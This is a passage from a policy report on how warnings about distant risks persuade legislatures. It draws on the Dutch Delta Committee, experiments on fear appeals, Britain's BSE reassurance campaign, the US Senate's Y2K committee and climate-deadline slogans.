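The committee also had to turn down a plan to build tulip-shaped islands off the coast, which was popular in late 2007. Veerman liked the plan, as did his party, Dutch industry and an innovation council led by the prime minister. Parliament had voted to have it studied. Stive had doubts. The committee recommended putting sand on the beaches instead and explained why in an appendix, with support from leading coastal engineers.

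Meanwhile, members and staff tested draft recommendations with political parties, provincial councils, officials, research institutes and the water industry. Outside experts checked the report for mistakes. The committee negotiated with KNMI over how to present the committee's high figures alongside KNMI's own because, one interviewee admitted, it could not risk KNMI calling them rubbish. The cabinet responded nine days after the report, but the persuasion had taken much longer, and Vink writes that the quick reply had been orchestrated.

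The public reception was also warm. *Reacties op plannen 2e Deltacommissie* (2008), published in the nature journal De Levende Natuur, remarked that a state committee's work could seldom have met with so much approval. Environmental groups approved too. The Dutch branch of WWF welcomed the idea of treating water as an ally as well as an enemy, which suggests that the talk of opportunity won over at least one group that might have opposed a programme of bigger dykes.

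### Other explanations

The Dutch might have accepted the same advice even if the committee had shown none of this skill. They remember the 1953 flood, and the report appealed to that memory. They trust the institutions that manage their water and are used to negotiating such questions across party lines. People Vink interviewed said flood safety unites the country. An advocate elsewhere, or one working on a risk with no such history, would start from a much weaker position.

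But the Netherlands had all of these advantages in 2006, when a quarter of its defences failed the audit, so they cannot explain why the large new commitment came in 2008. They also do not guarantee agreement. In the 1970s, opposition from the fishing industry and conservation groups forced the government to redesign the Eastern Scheldt barrier, even though memories of the flood were much fresher. The committee's party links were also narrow, since Veerman and the mayor both belonged to parties in the governing coalition.

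Timing explains more, because the committee reported while the public was, in Downs's terms, alarmed and enthusiastic about climate change, before interest declined. Vink counted articles on climate change in *NRC Handelsblad*, a leading newspaper, and found a steep rise after 2004 and a fall after 2009. The coalition that took office in 2007 gave climate change its own heading in its programme. Dewulf and Boezeman's *Climate Change Communication in the Netherlands* dates the turning point to late 2009, with the Copenhagen climate summit and a controversy over leaked emails between climate scientists. By then, adaptation to climate change was well established in flood policy. Hurricane Katrina fell in the same period and may have made failed levees easier to imagine, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the climate coverage.

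The way the committee spread the cost probably helped too. It proposed to pay for the work with loans and part of the state's natural gas revenues, so no group of taxpayers would obviously bear the cost. The committee also blamed nobody. The 1996 programme had traced flood risk partly to dykes and to building on flood plains, which implied that someone was at fault. Vink points out that in 2008 the threat came from outside and faced everyone. Jacobs and Boston would expect both choices to weaken resistance from organised groups.

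Favourable timing and a receptive country seem to explain why the Dutch listened in 2008. They do not explain why the committee asked for much more than repairs to failing dykes, or why so few people opposed the request. Preparation behind the scenes is a better-supported explanation than framing, because Vink's interviewees could describe particular objections and how the committee dealt with them. Verduijn and colleagues show that the committee's frame and its success went together, but nobody can say how much the frame contributed without comparing a similar committee that made the same request in plainer language.

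The cabinet endorsed the report in a letter of 12 September 2008. That counts only as a public statement on the scale of outcomes. The law that gave the new flood fund its legal basis did not take effect until January 2012.

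## How much fear and how much reassurance should a warning carry?

The Delta Committee frightened its readers about how bad a flood could be and reassured them that there was time to prevent one. Psychologists have been testing similar mixtures of fear and reassurance since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change what people do by stressing how severe a threat is and how exposed they are to it. Here too, nearly all the participants were students or other members of the public, and most of them were deciding about their own smoking, driving or vaccinations rather than a public budget.

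### How people respond to a threat

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model*, which remains one of the main theories of how fear appeals work. In this model, people make two judgements in order. They first assess the threat by considering how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the harm seems minor or unlikely, they lose interest and the message has no effect.

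If a threat seems serious, people become afraid and judge whether a response would work and whether they can carry it out. People with high *efficacy*, meaning they believe both, try to reduce the danger, while people with low efficacy reduce their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the messenger exaggerates. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who doubt that they can stop texting and persuade themselves that they can text safely.

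| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted response | A legislator's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | Ignores the message | "That flood is a century away." |
| High | High | Acts to reduce the danger | "The barrier would hold, and we can pay for it." |
| High | Low | Denies or avoids the threat | "Those forecasts are always exaggerated." |

Legislators tend not to feel threatened by distant, uncertain risks, such as a flood that will probably come after they have left office. They also have more reason than a smoker to doubt that they can act on a warning. A smoker can quit alone, but a legislator needs a majority, a budget, a competent agency and successors who keep funding the work.

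### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, averages the effects of frightening messages on attitudes, intentions and behaviour across 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a group that received a frightening message with a group that received a milder one, a neutral one or none.

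The average effect was small but real, at *d* = 0.29. Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the more frightening message would be closer to what it recommended about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Fear appeals had a larger effect when the message included a statement about efficacy, such as a claim that condoms work and are easy to use (0.43, compared with 0.21 without one). Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work better with efficacy statements but still work without them, and they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

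In 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one (*d* = −0.05). The researchers concluded that fear beyond a moderate level is useless but harmless. The claim that it is harmless is less secure. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with a harm as large as the average benefit of fear appeals in the whole review.

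Fear appeals were also about twice as effective when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination (0.43), as when they asked for a repeated one, such as regular exercise (0.21). If legislators respond the same way, fear will be better at winning one vote for a flood barrier than at winning 30 annual budgets for its upkeep. Messages that stressed only the severity of a harm improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could not be distinguished from zero. Messages that also stressed the audience's own exposure changed all three, but an honest warning about a remote danger can usually stress only severity.

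The effects also varied widely around these averages, and about 85% of that variation reflected real differences in effect rather than chance. The average effect was 0.34 in the 145 samples of university students and 0.14 in the 45 samples from the general population, though that gap may be due to chance. The average age was 23, and few legislators resemble the typical participant. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and few of the messages were like a warning about a national risk.

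### The dispute over efficacy

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) think this evidence overstates how well fear works. In *Threatening communication*, they included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, so that some people received both, some received one and some received neither. Only six studies qualified. In those six, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

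The disagreement is partly about what should count as success. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged behaviour together with attitudes and intentions, and people often fail to do what they intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. The one study that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed behaviour separately and report that the results agreed with their main ones.

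The two reviews also dealt with efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained a statement about efficacy, but most of the original experimenters had not varied this on purpose, so the messages with such statements may have been better in other ways too. Peters and colleagues avoided that problem, but six studies are weak evidence that fear does nothing without efficacy.

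The dispute continued in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that confronting people with the consequences of their behaviour changes it only in rare circumstances. White and Albarracín replied the same year, in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

The remaining disagreement has limited importance for an advocate, because both sides find that fear works better when people believe they can do something, and neither finds much value in frightening people who feel helpless. The 0.71 is rough, but it suggests that a credible solution does more for a worried audience than another description of the danger, so a committee that already accepts the flood risk probably needs to hear about the barrier.

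Naming a solution does not make it credible, though. In a second article also called *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2014) interviewed 33 Dutch people involved in health campaigns, including three politicians, one of them a member of parliament. Many interviewees thought that naming the recommended behaviour was enough to make a frightening message safe. The researchers disagreed, because telling smokers to quit does not make them feel able to. Ending a frightening speech with the name of a bill is a similar mistake if members doubt the bill would work or pass.

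People less involved in designing campaigns tended to favour threatening messages more. One politician approved of showing parents brain scans of children who drank alcohol, because it made people think. Politicians may therefore like frightening messages as a way to influence voters, but three interviews can't establish that, and they provide no evidence about how politicians respond to such messages themselves.

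### Threats that nobody can stop alone

Climate change is closer to the risks a legislature handles. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information about it. They also had trees planted according to how much of a tedious number-checking task each participant completed.

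Of the 11 interventions tested, a gloomy message about the consequences of climate change, meant to produce negative emotions, most increased willingness to share information, by about 12%. The largest increase in belief was 2.3%, from making climate change feel closer to people's own lives, and the largest increase in policy support was 2.6%, from having people write a letter to somebody in a future generation. None of the interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it, including the gloomy message. Most of the benefits were limited to people who were not already sceptical.

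The gloomy message worked best on the outcome that took the least effort, much as the emails about AI got clicks from legislative offices. Tree planting might have dropped for a mundane reason, such as participants getting tired, so the drop is weak evidence that gloom discourages effort, but it is better evidence that gloom doesn't increase it.

Some campaigners go further and ask governments to declare an emergency. Patterson and colleagues (2021) reviewed the social science on emergency frames in *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability*. They found no single effect and set out five dimensions along which the effects can vary. For example, an emergency frame might mobilise people or exhaust them, and it might give more power to whoever is already in charge.

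The British House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency on 1 May 2019. The motion created no duty and provided no money. Parliament adopted a binding target of net zero emissions the following month. The declaration may have helped, but the government's climate advisers had been working on their recommendation for that target since the previous autumn, and they published it the day after the motion.

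For a distant, uncertain risk, "emergency" also signals alarm where an advocate needs urgency, and it invites measures that work quickly and end soon.

### Does good news help?

If fear leads people to act only when they believe action can work, evidence of progress should help, because it shows them that the problem can be solved. Scholars of social movements have long argued that people join a cause only when they think the situation can change. But good news can also make the threat look smaller, and the extended parallel process model predicts that people lose interest when a threat seems small.

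An experiment by Hornsey and Fielding (2016) supports the worry about good news. They gave people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing carbon emissions. *Stories of Policy Success and Failure* (Thorson and Pralle, 2024) reports that the optimistic message did not increase political engagement, and that it lowered people's sense of threat and, with it, their sense that they needed to act. Similarly, Shepherd and Kay (2014) found that people who read about the government's competence in handling economic and environmental disasters were less politically engaged than people who read about its incompetence.

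Thorson and Pralle describe a dilemma for advocates. Stories of failure may make an issue seem urgent but persuade people that the government can't solve it, while stories of success may do the reverse. To test this, they showed 398 American adults a mock newspaper review of a real policy on child health, education or the environment. The article cited studies showing that the policy had either worked or failed, and included a picture of Congress stamped "Success" or "Failure".

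People who read about failure trusted the government to handle the issue less than those who read about success, by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups rated the issue as equally important and were equally willing to help an organisation working on it. Failure stories therefore led to less trust than success stories, without the expected gain in urgency.

This pilot study was small for detecting modest effects. It had no neutral group, so the gap could come from success stories raising trust, failure stories lowering it, or both. People also rated the importance of the issues at about 4 out of 5, which left limited room for a failure story to raise the score. Still, an advocate who tells a legislature that every previous flood programme failed should expect some members to conclude that the next one will fail too.

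Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, tested the effect of good news on about 6,000 Americans who accepted that people cause climate change but did not know that their government had recently made progress on it. Some watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history. The video barely raised their belief that the government responds to citizens (by 0.07 standard deviations) and did not change how much they did about climate change.

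Half of those who saw this video then watched a five-minute cartoon in which a young woman whose dog has died in a heatwave organises a march that helps bring about a climate law. The cartoon raised belief in the government's responsiveness by a further 0.5 standard deviations and donations to climate lobbying groups by 19%. It also made viewers 54% more likely to look for information about climate marches. It had no detectable effect on emails to Congress, the outcome that most directly involves a legislature.

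The cartoon may have worked better because it showed how people brought the law about, whereas the first video mostly described the law. An advocate could likewise tell legislators the true story of how an earlier parliament found the money and got a barrier built. But that might not persuade them, since in the childcare experiment a story that persuaded the public failed with state legislators.

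The video about the law did not reduce what people did, although it was good news and the work of Hornsey and Fielding might have suggested otherwise. It ended by telling viewers that the law was a big step but that the country still needed major cuts in emissions, which may have kept the threat in their minds. The viewers were also already unusually worried about climate change, and only 9% of them were Republicans, so a less committed audience might have done less after watching it.

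### Confidence in the dykes

Even well-founded reassurance, as in the Netherlands, may make people less inclined to prepare. In *Emotions, Trust, and Perceived Risk*, Terpstra (2011) surveyed more than 1,000 residents of three Dutch communities exposed to flooding. People with more trust in the public flood defences thought a flood less likely and dreaded it less, and in turn they were less inclined to prepare for one. A survey cannot prove that trust was the cause, but the extended parallel process model predicts this pattern.

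Dutch flood defences are very good, so the residents' trust in them was reasonable. But that trust becomes a problem when the country has to decide on something that engineering may not be able to fix later, such as where to build houses. In 2022 the Dutch government adopted a policy of letting water and soil conditions guide planning, which could put some low-lying sites off limits. Richter (2024), in *Banking on Optimism*, describes how some hydraulic engineers opposed making the policy legally binding. One of them, Ties Rijcken, had defended building thousands of homes in flood-prone areas in an article called "Water is Coming, but Don't be Afraid". According to Richter, the article relied on old forecasts of 26 to 82 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, even though the IPCC no longer ruled out 2 m.

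In March 2024 a newspaper covering a government study said in its headline that the country would remain "safe and liveable" even with 5 m of sea-level rise. The minister called it good news that nobody had to choose a strategy the next day. Richter points out that the measures in the detailed reports would be very disruptive. He expects the publicity to bring back complacency and make those measures harder to carry out.

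Richter is arguing for the planning policy and offers no survey showing that anyone became complacent. The engineers also have a case, because the country is short of homes and, if they are right about what dykes can do, keeping people off low land would give up a lot of housing for little safety. But the headline left out the study's most important point for a legislature, which is that the country could stay safe if it paid for the works. Members who read only the headline would have no reason to vote for them.

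### The British campaign to reassure people about beef

The best-known failure of official reassurance is probably the British government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Vets identified this fatal brain disease in British cattle in November 1986. It had spread because farmers fed cattle protein made from the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef, and any human cases would take years to appear.

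In February 1989, a group of scientists led by Sir Richard Southwood told the government that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". The government had banned cattle remains from cattle feed in 1988, and in November 1989 it banned the organs most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

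In May 1990 a cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could pass between species. The government's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, responded that British beef "can be eaten safely by everyone". The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Ministers and officials kept giving similar assurances for almost six years. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told parliament about ten people with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE.

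Lord Phillips's inquiry into BSE reported in October 2000, when more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of variant CJD, the human form of the disease. It found that ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote and had not lied about it. It also rejected the theory that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers as a matter of policy. The government was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry concluded that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in official statements about risk.

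The Southwood group's caveat was lost, and the inquiry found that officials cited the group's provisional opinion as if it were a scientific certainty. The Delta Committee's figures also lost some of their qualifications in shorter versions, but that error made the danger look greater.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions. The safety of beef depended on removing the banned organs, an unpleasant job that slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had to do carefully. They had repeatedly heard that the danger was remote, and the inquiry found that this belief affected how rigorously people carried out the rules. In 1995, inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that were meant to be clean.

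Many of the victims had probably eaten infected meat before the ban of 1989, and better communication could not have helped them, so the reassurance does not deserve most of the blame for the deaths. It more clearly led to lax enforcement and a loss of trust. The usual criticism of Acheson and Gummer also relies partly on hindsight. The scientists did think harm unlikely, and if they had been right, few people would remember the beefburger. But such a promise is dangerous even when it is likely to be right, because the public will judge an official by the times he is wrong. An official who calls something safe when there is a 5% chance that it isn't will be wrong one time in 20.

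### "If we act"

In 1990, an official could instead have said, without causing panic, "Scientists think it unlikely that people can catch BSE, but they are not certain. The law bans the riskiest parts of the animal from food. Beef is safe only if slaughterhouses obey that law, so inspectors will visit without notice and publish what they find."

This is *conditional assurance*, or "we can control this if we act", whereas Acheson's statement was *unconditional assurance*, or "this is under control". In the extended parallel process model, conditional assurance raises efficacy and leaves the threat in place, while unconditional assurance removes the threat. A legislature has no reason to spend money if it hears unconditional assurance, or if it hears only "it is too late".

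The condition attached to a reassurance has to be specific enough for somebody to check. "Safe as long as we remain vigilant" is too vague, because nobody can tell whether vigilance has lapsed. "Safe until about 2050 if the dykes pass inspection every five years" gives a measure, a date and a test. A legislator can ask a food ministry, a dyke engineer or an AI company what the safety depends on and who would notice if that condition were no longer met.

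Officials have understandable reasons to prefer unconditional reassurance. It is shorter, calms people faster and does not commit them to publishing an embarrassing inspection. It is also sometimes true, and an official who never admits that a danger is over will eventually lose credibility too. Officials can reasonably say that a dyke is sound once it has passed its tests, provided they also say when the next tests are due.

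The case for conditional assurance still rests mostly on theory and on what went wrong without it. Researchers could test it by sending legislators the same briefing with either form of assurance and comparing how they treat the bill. Of these experiments, the one closest to such a test used a video about the Inflation Reduction Act that reminded viewers of the cuts still to come. Viewers were no more active after watching it than before.

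## Do deadlines keep legislatures acting?

Some advocates build their whole warning around a date, like the one in "safe until about 2050 if the dykes pass inspection." A date gives legislators something to plan for and lets voters check their progress. But members can also use it to judge how long they can wait, and if it passes without incident, whoever named it can lose credibility. Whether a date helps or harms depends largely on where it came from.

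| Source of the date | Example | Attention | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem sets it | 1 January 2000, when many computers would misread the year | Rises steeply as the date nears, then stops | Nobody can dispute the date, only the likely damage |
| Forecasters estimate it from a model | The year when the US Social Security trust fund runs out | Returns with each new estimate, but stays weak while the date is far off | Can survive revisions if forecasters publish their methods |
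| Somebody chooses it as a target | The United Nations development goals for 2030 | Gives people a regular occasion to check progress | A miss reflects on those who had to act, unless somebody called it the last chance |
| Somebody asserts it for effect | "12 years" to save the climate | Can rise very quickly | Suffers if the date passes without the promised disaster |

Estimates of when a pension fund will run out or when advanced AI will arrive change as forecasters learn more. Social Security's trustees publish a new estimate every year. In 1997 they expected the combined retirement and disability funds to run out in 2029, in 2004 they said 2042, and in 2025 they said 2034. Because they explain their assumptions, revising the date does not make them look dishonest.

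But Congress has not acted early on these estimates. Forecasters expected the 1977 tax increase to keep the retirement fund solvent until 2029, yet by the time Congress passed the next reform in 1983, the fund was within months of being unable to pay full benefits on time. Congress has passed nothing comparable since. This is partly because the trustees' headline date is the date of the harm. A legislature needs to know the latest safe date to start, which may be much earlier, as with a dyke that takes 25 years to build.

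### The year 2000 problem

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored each year as two digits, writing 66 for 1966. They assumed somebody would replace their programs long before 2000. Instead, later programmers built new software on top of the old, and banks, power companies and government agencies came to depend on it. When 99 became 00, a program might mistake 2000 for 1900 and miscalculate a payment or stop working.

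Finding all the dates was hard, though correcting each one was easy. In a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1999), Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, compared the search to inspecting every rivet in the Golden Gate Bridge, during rush hour, to find the one in seven that was faulty. The Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check.

The date was certain, but for years Congress took no interest in it. Bennett told the Senate that his colleague Conrad Burns had been involved in hearings on the problem in the early 1990s and found that nobody paid attention. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the likely effects and urged President Clinton to put one official in charge. Clinton did so only in February 1998, when he chose John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office. On 2 April 1998,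 21 months before the date, the Senate unanimously created a special committee, with Bennett as chairman and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, as vice-chairman.

In its first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem tried to explain the delay. It said that the problem competed poorly with trade agreements and military operations, that the costs were hard to justify to taxpayers, and that few leaders wanted their names on a repair that might fail. Legislatures put off flood defences for much the same reasons. The Year 2000 problem's fixed date did not remove those reasons, but it limited how long people could use them to justify waiting.

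### "Preparation or Panic?"

The special committee had no power to pass laws, so it relied on hearings, letters and reports. Bennett and Dodd already knew that hearings could prompt regulators to act. When they questioned bank regulators on an earlier subcommittee, they learned that examiners were not asking banks about the problem and that the regulators' own computers would fail in 2000. Bennett's son-in-law, who worked for a large bank, later told him that the examiners who visited it now seemed to be concerned only with that problem.

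On 2 October 1998 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem held a hearing on emergency services, subtitled "Preparation or Panic?". In the transcript, *Emergency Planning for the Year 2000* (1999), Dodd counted 455 days to the end of 1999 and complained that agencies could not plan because nobody had told them which systems were likely to fail. Koskinen, who had a clock on his desk counting down the days, said he was uneasy too. Dodd urged him to give agencies earlier dates of their own, such as 15 December or 10 January, because there was "nothing like having a mark out there". The end of 1999 was a fixed deadline, but it was too far away for agencies to organise their work around, so somebody had to set earlier ones.

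The senators struggled to settle on a tone. Gordon Smith had been telling people in Oregon to prepare without panicking until he saw a television report about Lubbock, Texas. The city had moved its calendar forward as a test and found that essential services shut down. If Lubbock was typical, Smith said, "maybe it's time to panic". Koskinen said other towns should copy Lubbock's test. Dodd said he was not an alarmist, because there was still time.

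Bennett described a single burning building and every computer involved in saving it. The fire alarm had to work, then the emergency telephone line, the dispatch system, the pump that fuelled the fire engine, the traffic lights and the water supply to the hydrant. This was frightening, but it also gave each official something to check. When he gave a similar talk to a Rotary Club in Utah, he told his listeners to ask their mayor about the water system. A man came up afterwards and said that he was the mayor, that he had no idea whether the water would run, and that he was going to find out.

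In March 1999, with 304 days left, the committee asked the Senate for another $300,000 to finish its work, which it received. Bennett said he wanted to be Paul Revere, who rode to warn American colonists that British troops were coming, and not Chicken Little, who tells everyone the sky is falling. He complained of a "cottage industry of panic" on the internet and predicted no more than a bump in the road for the United States. Asked how big a bump, he said he didn't know and knew of nobody who did. A week earlier, the committee had told colleagues that it could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist.

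By then Congress had already approved $3.35 billion in emergency money. The vote came in October 1998, and $1.1 billion of the money went to the Defense Department. That month Congress also passed a law protecting companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about their repairs in good faith. Bennett gave much of the credit for the money to the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Appropriations Committee, who also sat on the special committee. The people who controlled the budget had therefore helped investigate the problem, which probably did more for the request than any choice of words.

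### Reports that admitted bad news

Officials worried that Y2K warnings could do more damage than the computer failures themselves. Government Executive's *The Millennium Spin* (1999) cited a poll in which half of Americans planned to withdraw extra cash and a third planned to stockpile food. The Federal Reserve had ordered an extra $50 billion in currency. John Koskinen, who led the federal Y2K effort, feared that if 100 million people changed their behaviour in the same week, they would create the shortages they were preparing for.

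Saying little was risky too. Elaine Kolish of the Federal Trade Commission thought that silence could cause more panic than admitting that a repair was unfinished, and the Senate committee's spokesman complained that agencies had been too quiet. Officials replied that the public had shown little interest before 1999. The government's general information line took only 20 to 30 calls a month about the problem in 1998, while a dedicated line took more than 100,000 in its first three months in 1999. (Publicity for the new line must account for some of that.)

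From January 1999, Koskinen had industry groups publish quarterly progress reports. He recalls in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* that some groups, including the oil and gas industry, feared that admitting they were only 40% done would cause panic. Koskinen disagreed, telling them that people would believe a report of 40% because an industry that wanted to lie would say it had finished. People would also believe the industry when it later reported that the work was complete.

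This is a good argument for publishing unflattering figures, and the country did reach the new year without a run on the banks. But Koskinen was describing his own decision two decades later, and nobody measured how much the reports contributed. The reports also relied on industries to assess themselves, which the special committee compared to letting students grade their own tests. Some people could not be persuaded, and a measurable number of callers to the government's line accused the operators of covering up a disaster.

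Koskinen also planned to take the last evening flight from Washington to New York on 31 December 1999, to show that he trusted air travel. John Gummer had made a similar gesture with a beefburger, but an infection from beef could take years to appear, whereas Koskinen would find out within hours whether his confidence was justified.

### Was the spending necessary?

The new year brought hundreds of faults but no disaster. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a US spy satellite system stopped working properly. Systems for detecting dangerous winds failed at major American airports. Koskinen recalls that people began calling the effort an overreaction on New Year's Day. He had predicted this when he took the job, saying that everyone would ask what the fuss had been about if things went well, or who had been in charge if they went badly.

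Bennett replied to the critics in the Congressional Record (2000) with a story attributed to the comedian Bob Hope, who complained that the army's vaccinations were a waste of time because he had never fallen ill while touring abroad to entertain American troops. Bennett also pointed out that the committee had said in the last months of 1999 that serious problems in the United States were unlikely. Audiences had responded by quoting his earlier, more worrying speeches back at him. He had changed his forecast because the information had improved, as a forecaster should, but by then many people remembered only the earlier warnings.

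*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the effort had been justified. The committee was judging its own work. The best evidence against its conclusion is that countries that had started late had very little trouble, though the committee had expected them to have the most.

The sums involved make this more awkward. The committee cites an estimate that Americans spent $134 billion of the $320 billion spent worldwide, and says that the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets. If both figures are right, the country spent (134 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (186 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.2 times as much for the same quantity of computers as everybody else. (Other estimates of American spending run from $100 billion to $225 billion.)

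The committee offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use American tools and experience, and many did more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had realised. Some turned their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the repair. Others ran equipment by hand or kept extra staff on duty overnight. Governments also hid their problems. The official international website listed 32 countries as having had no incidents, though reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

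These explanations justify the repairs better than they justify the amount spent on them, because they imply that quicker and cheaper work, with extra staff on the night, was enough in many places. But if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools that made the late repairs so quick.

Some of the fear was also mistaken. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. By then organisations had spent much of the money.

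Some repairs were clearly necessary. When Utah ran its systems forward to 2000 on a duplicate site, it found the faults it had expected and many others. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, said that his department would have had serious problems without the work. But this does not show that $100 billion was the right amount to spend. Part of that money bought new equipment that organisations would have needed soon anyway, so the true cost of the precaution was lower. Given what people knew in 1998, spending too much was safer than spending too little.

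The special committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, as the Senate had planned from the start. Its members thought attacks on computer networks would be the next big danger, and noted that 15 agencies and nine congressional committees already shared responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure. But the date that had led everyone to work together had passed. Floods and pandemics have no such date, so a legislature that organises its work around one may stop acting while the risk remains.

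### "12 years" to save the climate

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that, at the current rate, the world would probably become 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. Headline writers turned this into a 12-year deadline to avoid a climate catastrophe.

The slogan left out the later end of the range and treated the year when the temperature might pass a chosen limit as the year when action would come too late. 2030 had some basis as a target, but missing it would not cause a sudden catastrophe. The IPCC had also found that emissions would need to fall by about 45% by then to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

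*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how scientists and politicians arrived at a countdown. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, and scientists converted the limit into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people could still emit. Dividing the remaining budget by annual emissions gives the time left. If 400 billion tonnes remained and the world emitted 40 billion a year (invented round figures), ten years would be left. The researchers understand the appeal of a countdown, because running out of time feels more urgent to most people than a tonne of carbon dioxide.

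They object that governments can extend such a deadline without solving the problem. A government can let the temperature pass the limit for a while and promise to bring it down again. Or it can use solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight while emissions continued. That would buy time, but only removing huge amounts of carbon from the air could make up for those emissions. A tight deadline makes such delays attractive. It can also lead politicians to judge a policy only by whether it meets the target, and not by whether it is fair or will last.

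Asayama and colleagues also expect political damage. Governments could use talk of an emergency to justify geoengineering or more authoritarian rule. Countdown clocks appeal mainly to people who already worry about the climate, and may alienate others whose support a lasting policy needs. Above all, climate damage is mostly gradual, so people who were told to expect a sudden catastrophe may stop trusting scientists when they don't see one. The researchers want the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly. Their article is an argument, though, and reports no data on how the slogan affected trust.

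Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), by Jesse Reynolds, gives examples of failed predictions and deadlines. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. In 2006 former vice president Al Gore gave the world ten years to take drastic measures before a point of no return. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris climate agreement, and six co-authors published targets for 2020 in an essay about having three years to safeguard the climate. They wanted electric vehicles to make up 15% of new car sales and climate action to receive $1 trillion a year. Electric vehicles made up 2.6% of sales in 2019, and the latest funding figure Reynolds could find was $546 billion. By his count, the world was not on track to meet any of the specific targets.

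Ehrlich was wrong, since famine on that scale never came. Gore's claim is harder to judge because nobody can see a point of no return. Missing the 2020 targets showed that governments and companies had done too little, which was what the essay had warned about. But the essay also said that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not start to fall by 2020. Reynolds argues that such language leaves supporters with little reason to keep trying and gives opponents something to use against them.

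Defenders of deadlines can reply that dates prompt people to act. Asayama and colleagues themselves connect the "12 years" headlines with school strikes, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and declarations of a climate emergency. But most of these rank low on the scale of outcomes. The British declaration, for example, provided no money and imposed no duties.

In an interview with Grist (2025), Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, accepted that the 1.5°C goal may have had "some mobilizing power initially" but said it did not help with the long-term work. By then 2024 had become the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Climate scientists average temperatures over 20 years or more, so one hot year does not establish a long-term breach, but two studies suggested that the world was entering one. The world may therefore pass the limit earlier than the slogan implied, without the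 sudden collapse it led people to expect.

Hulme prefers the approach of the UN's development goals, which also have a date, 2030, but no claim that 2031 will be too late to reduce poverty. Statutory carbon budgets use targets in another way, dividing a distant goal into a series of nearer ones.

### Does a known limit make people cooperate?

Experimental evidence supports being precise about danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 German students play a game in groups of ten. Each group had to buy enough poker chips to reach a threshold, and if it fell short, every member lost €15. A student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought also paid each member of the group €0.05.

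In one version, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range around 150, and a computer drew the actual number after they had bought their chips. Students first announced how much they intended to contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

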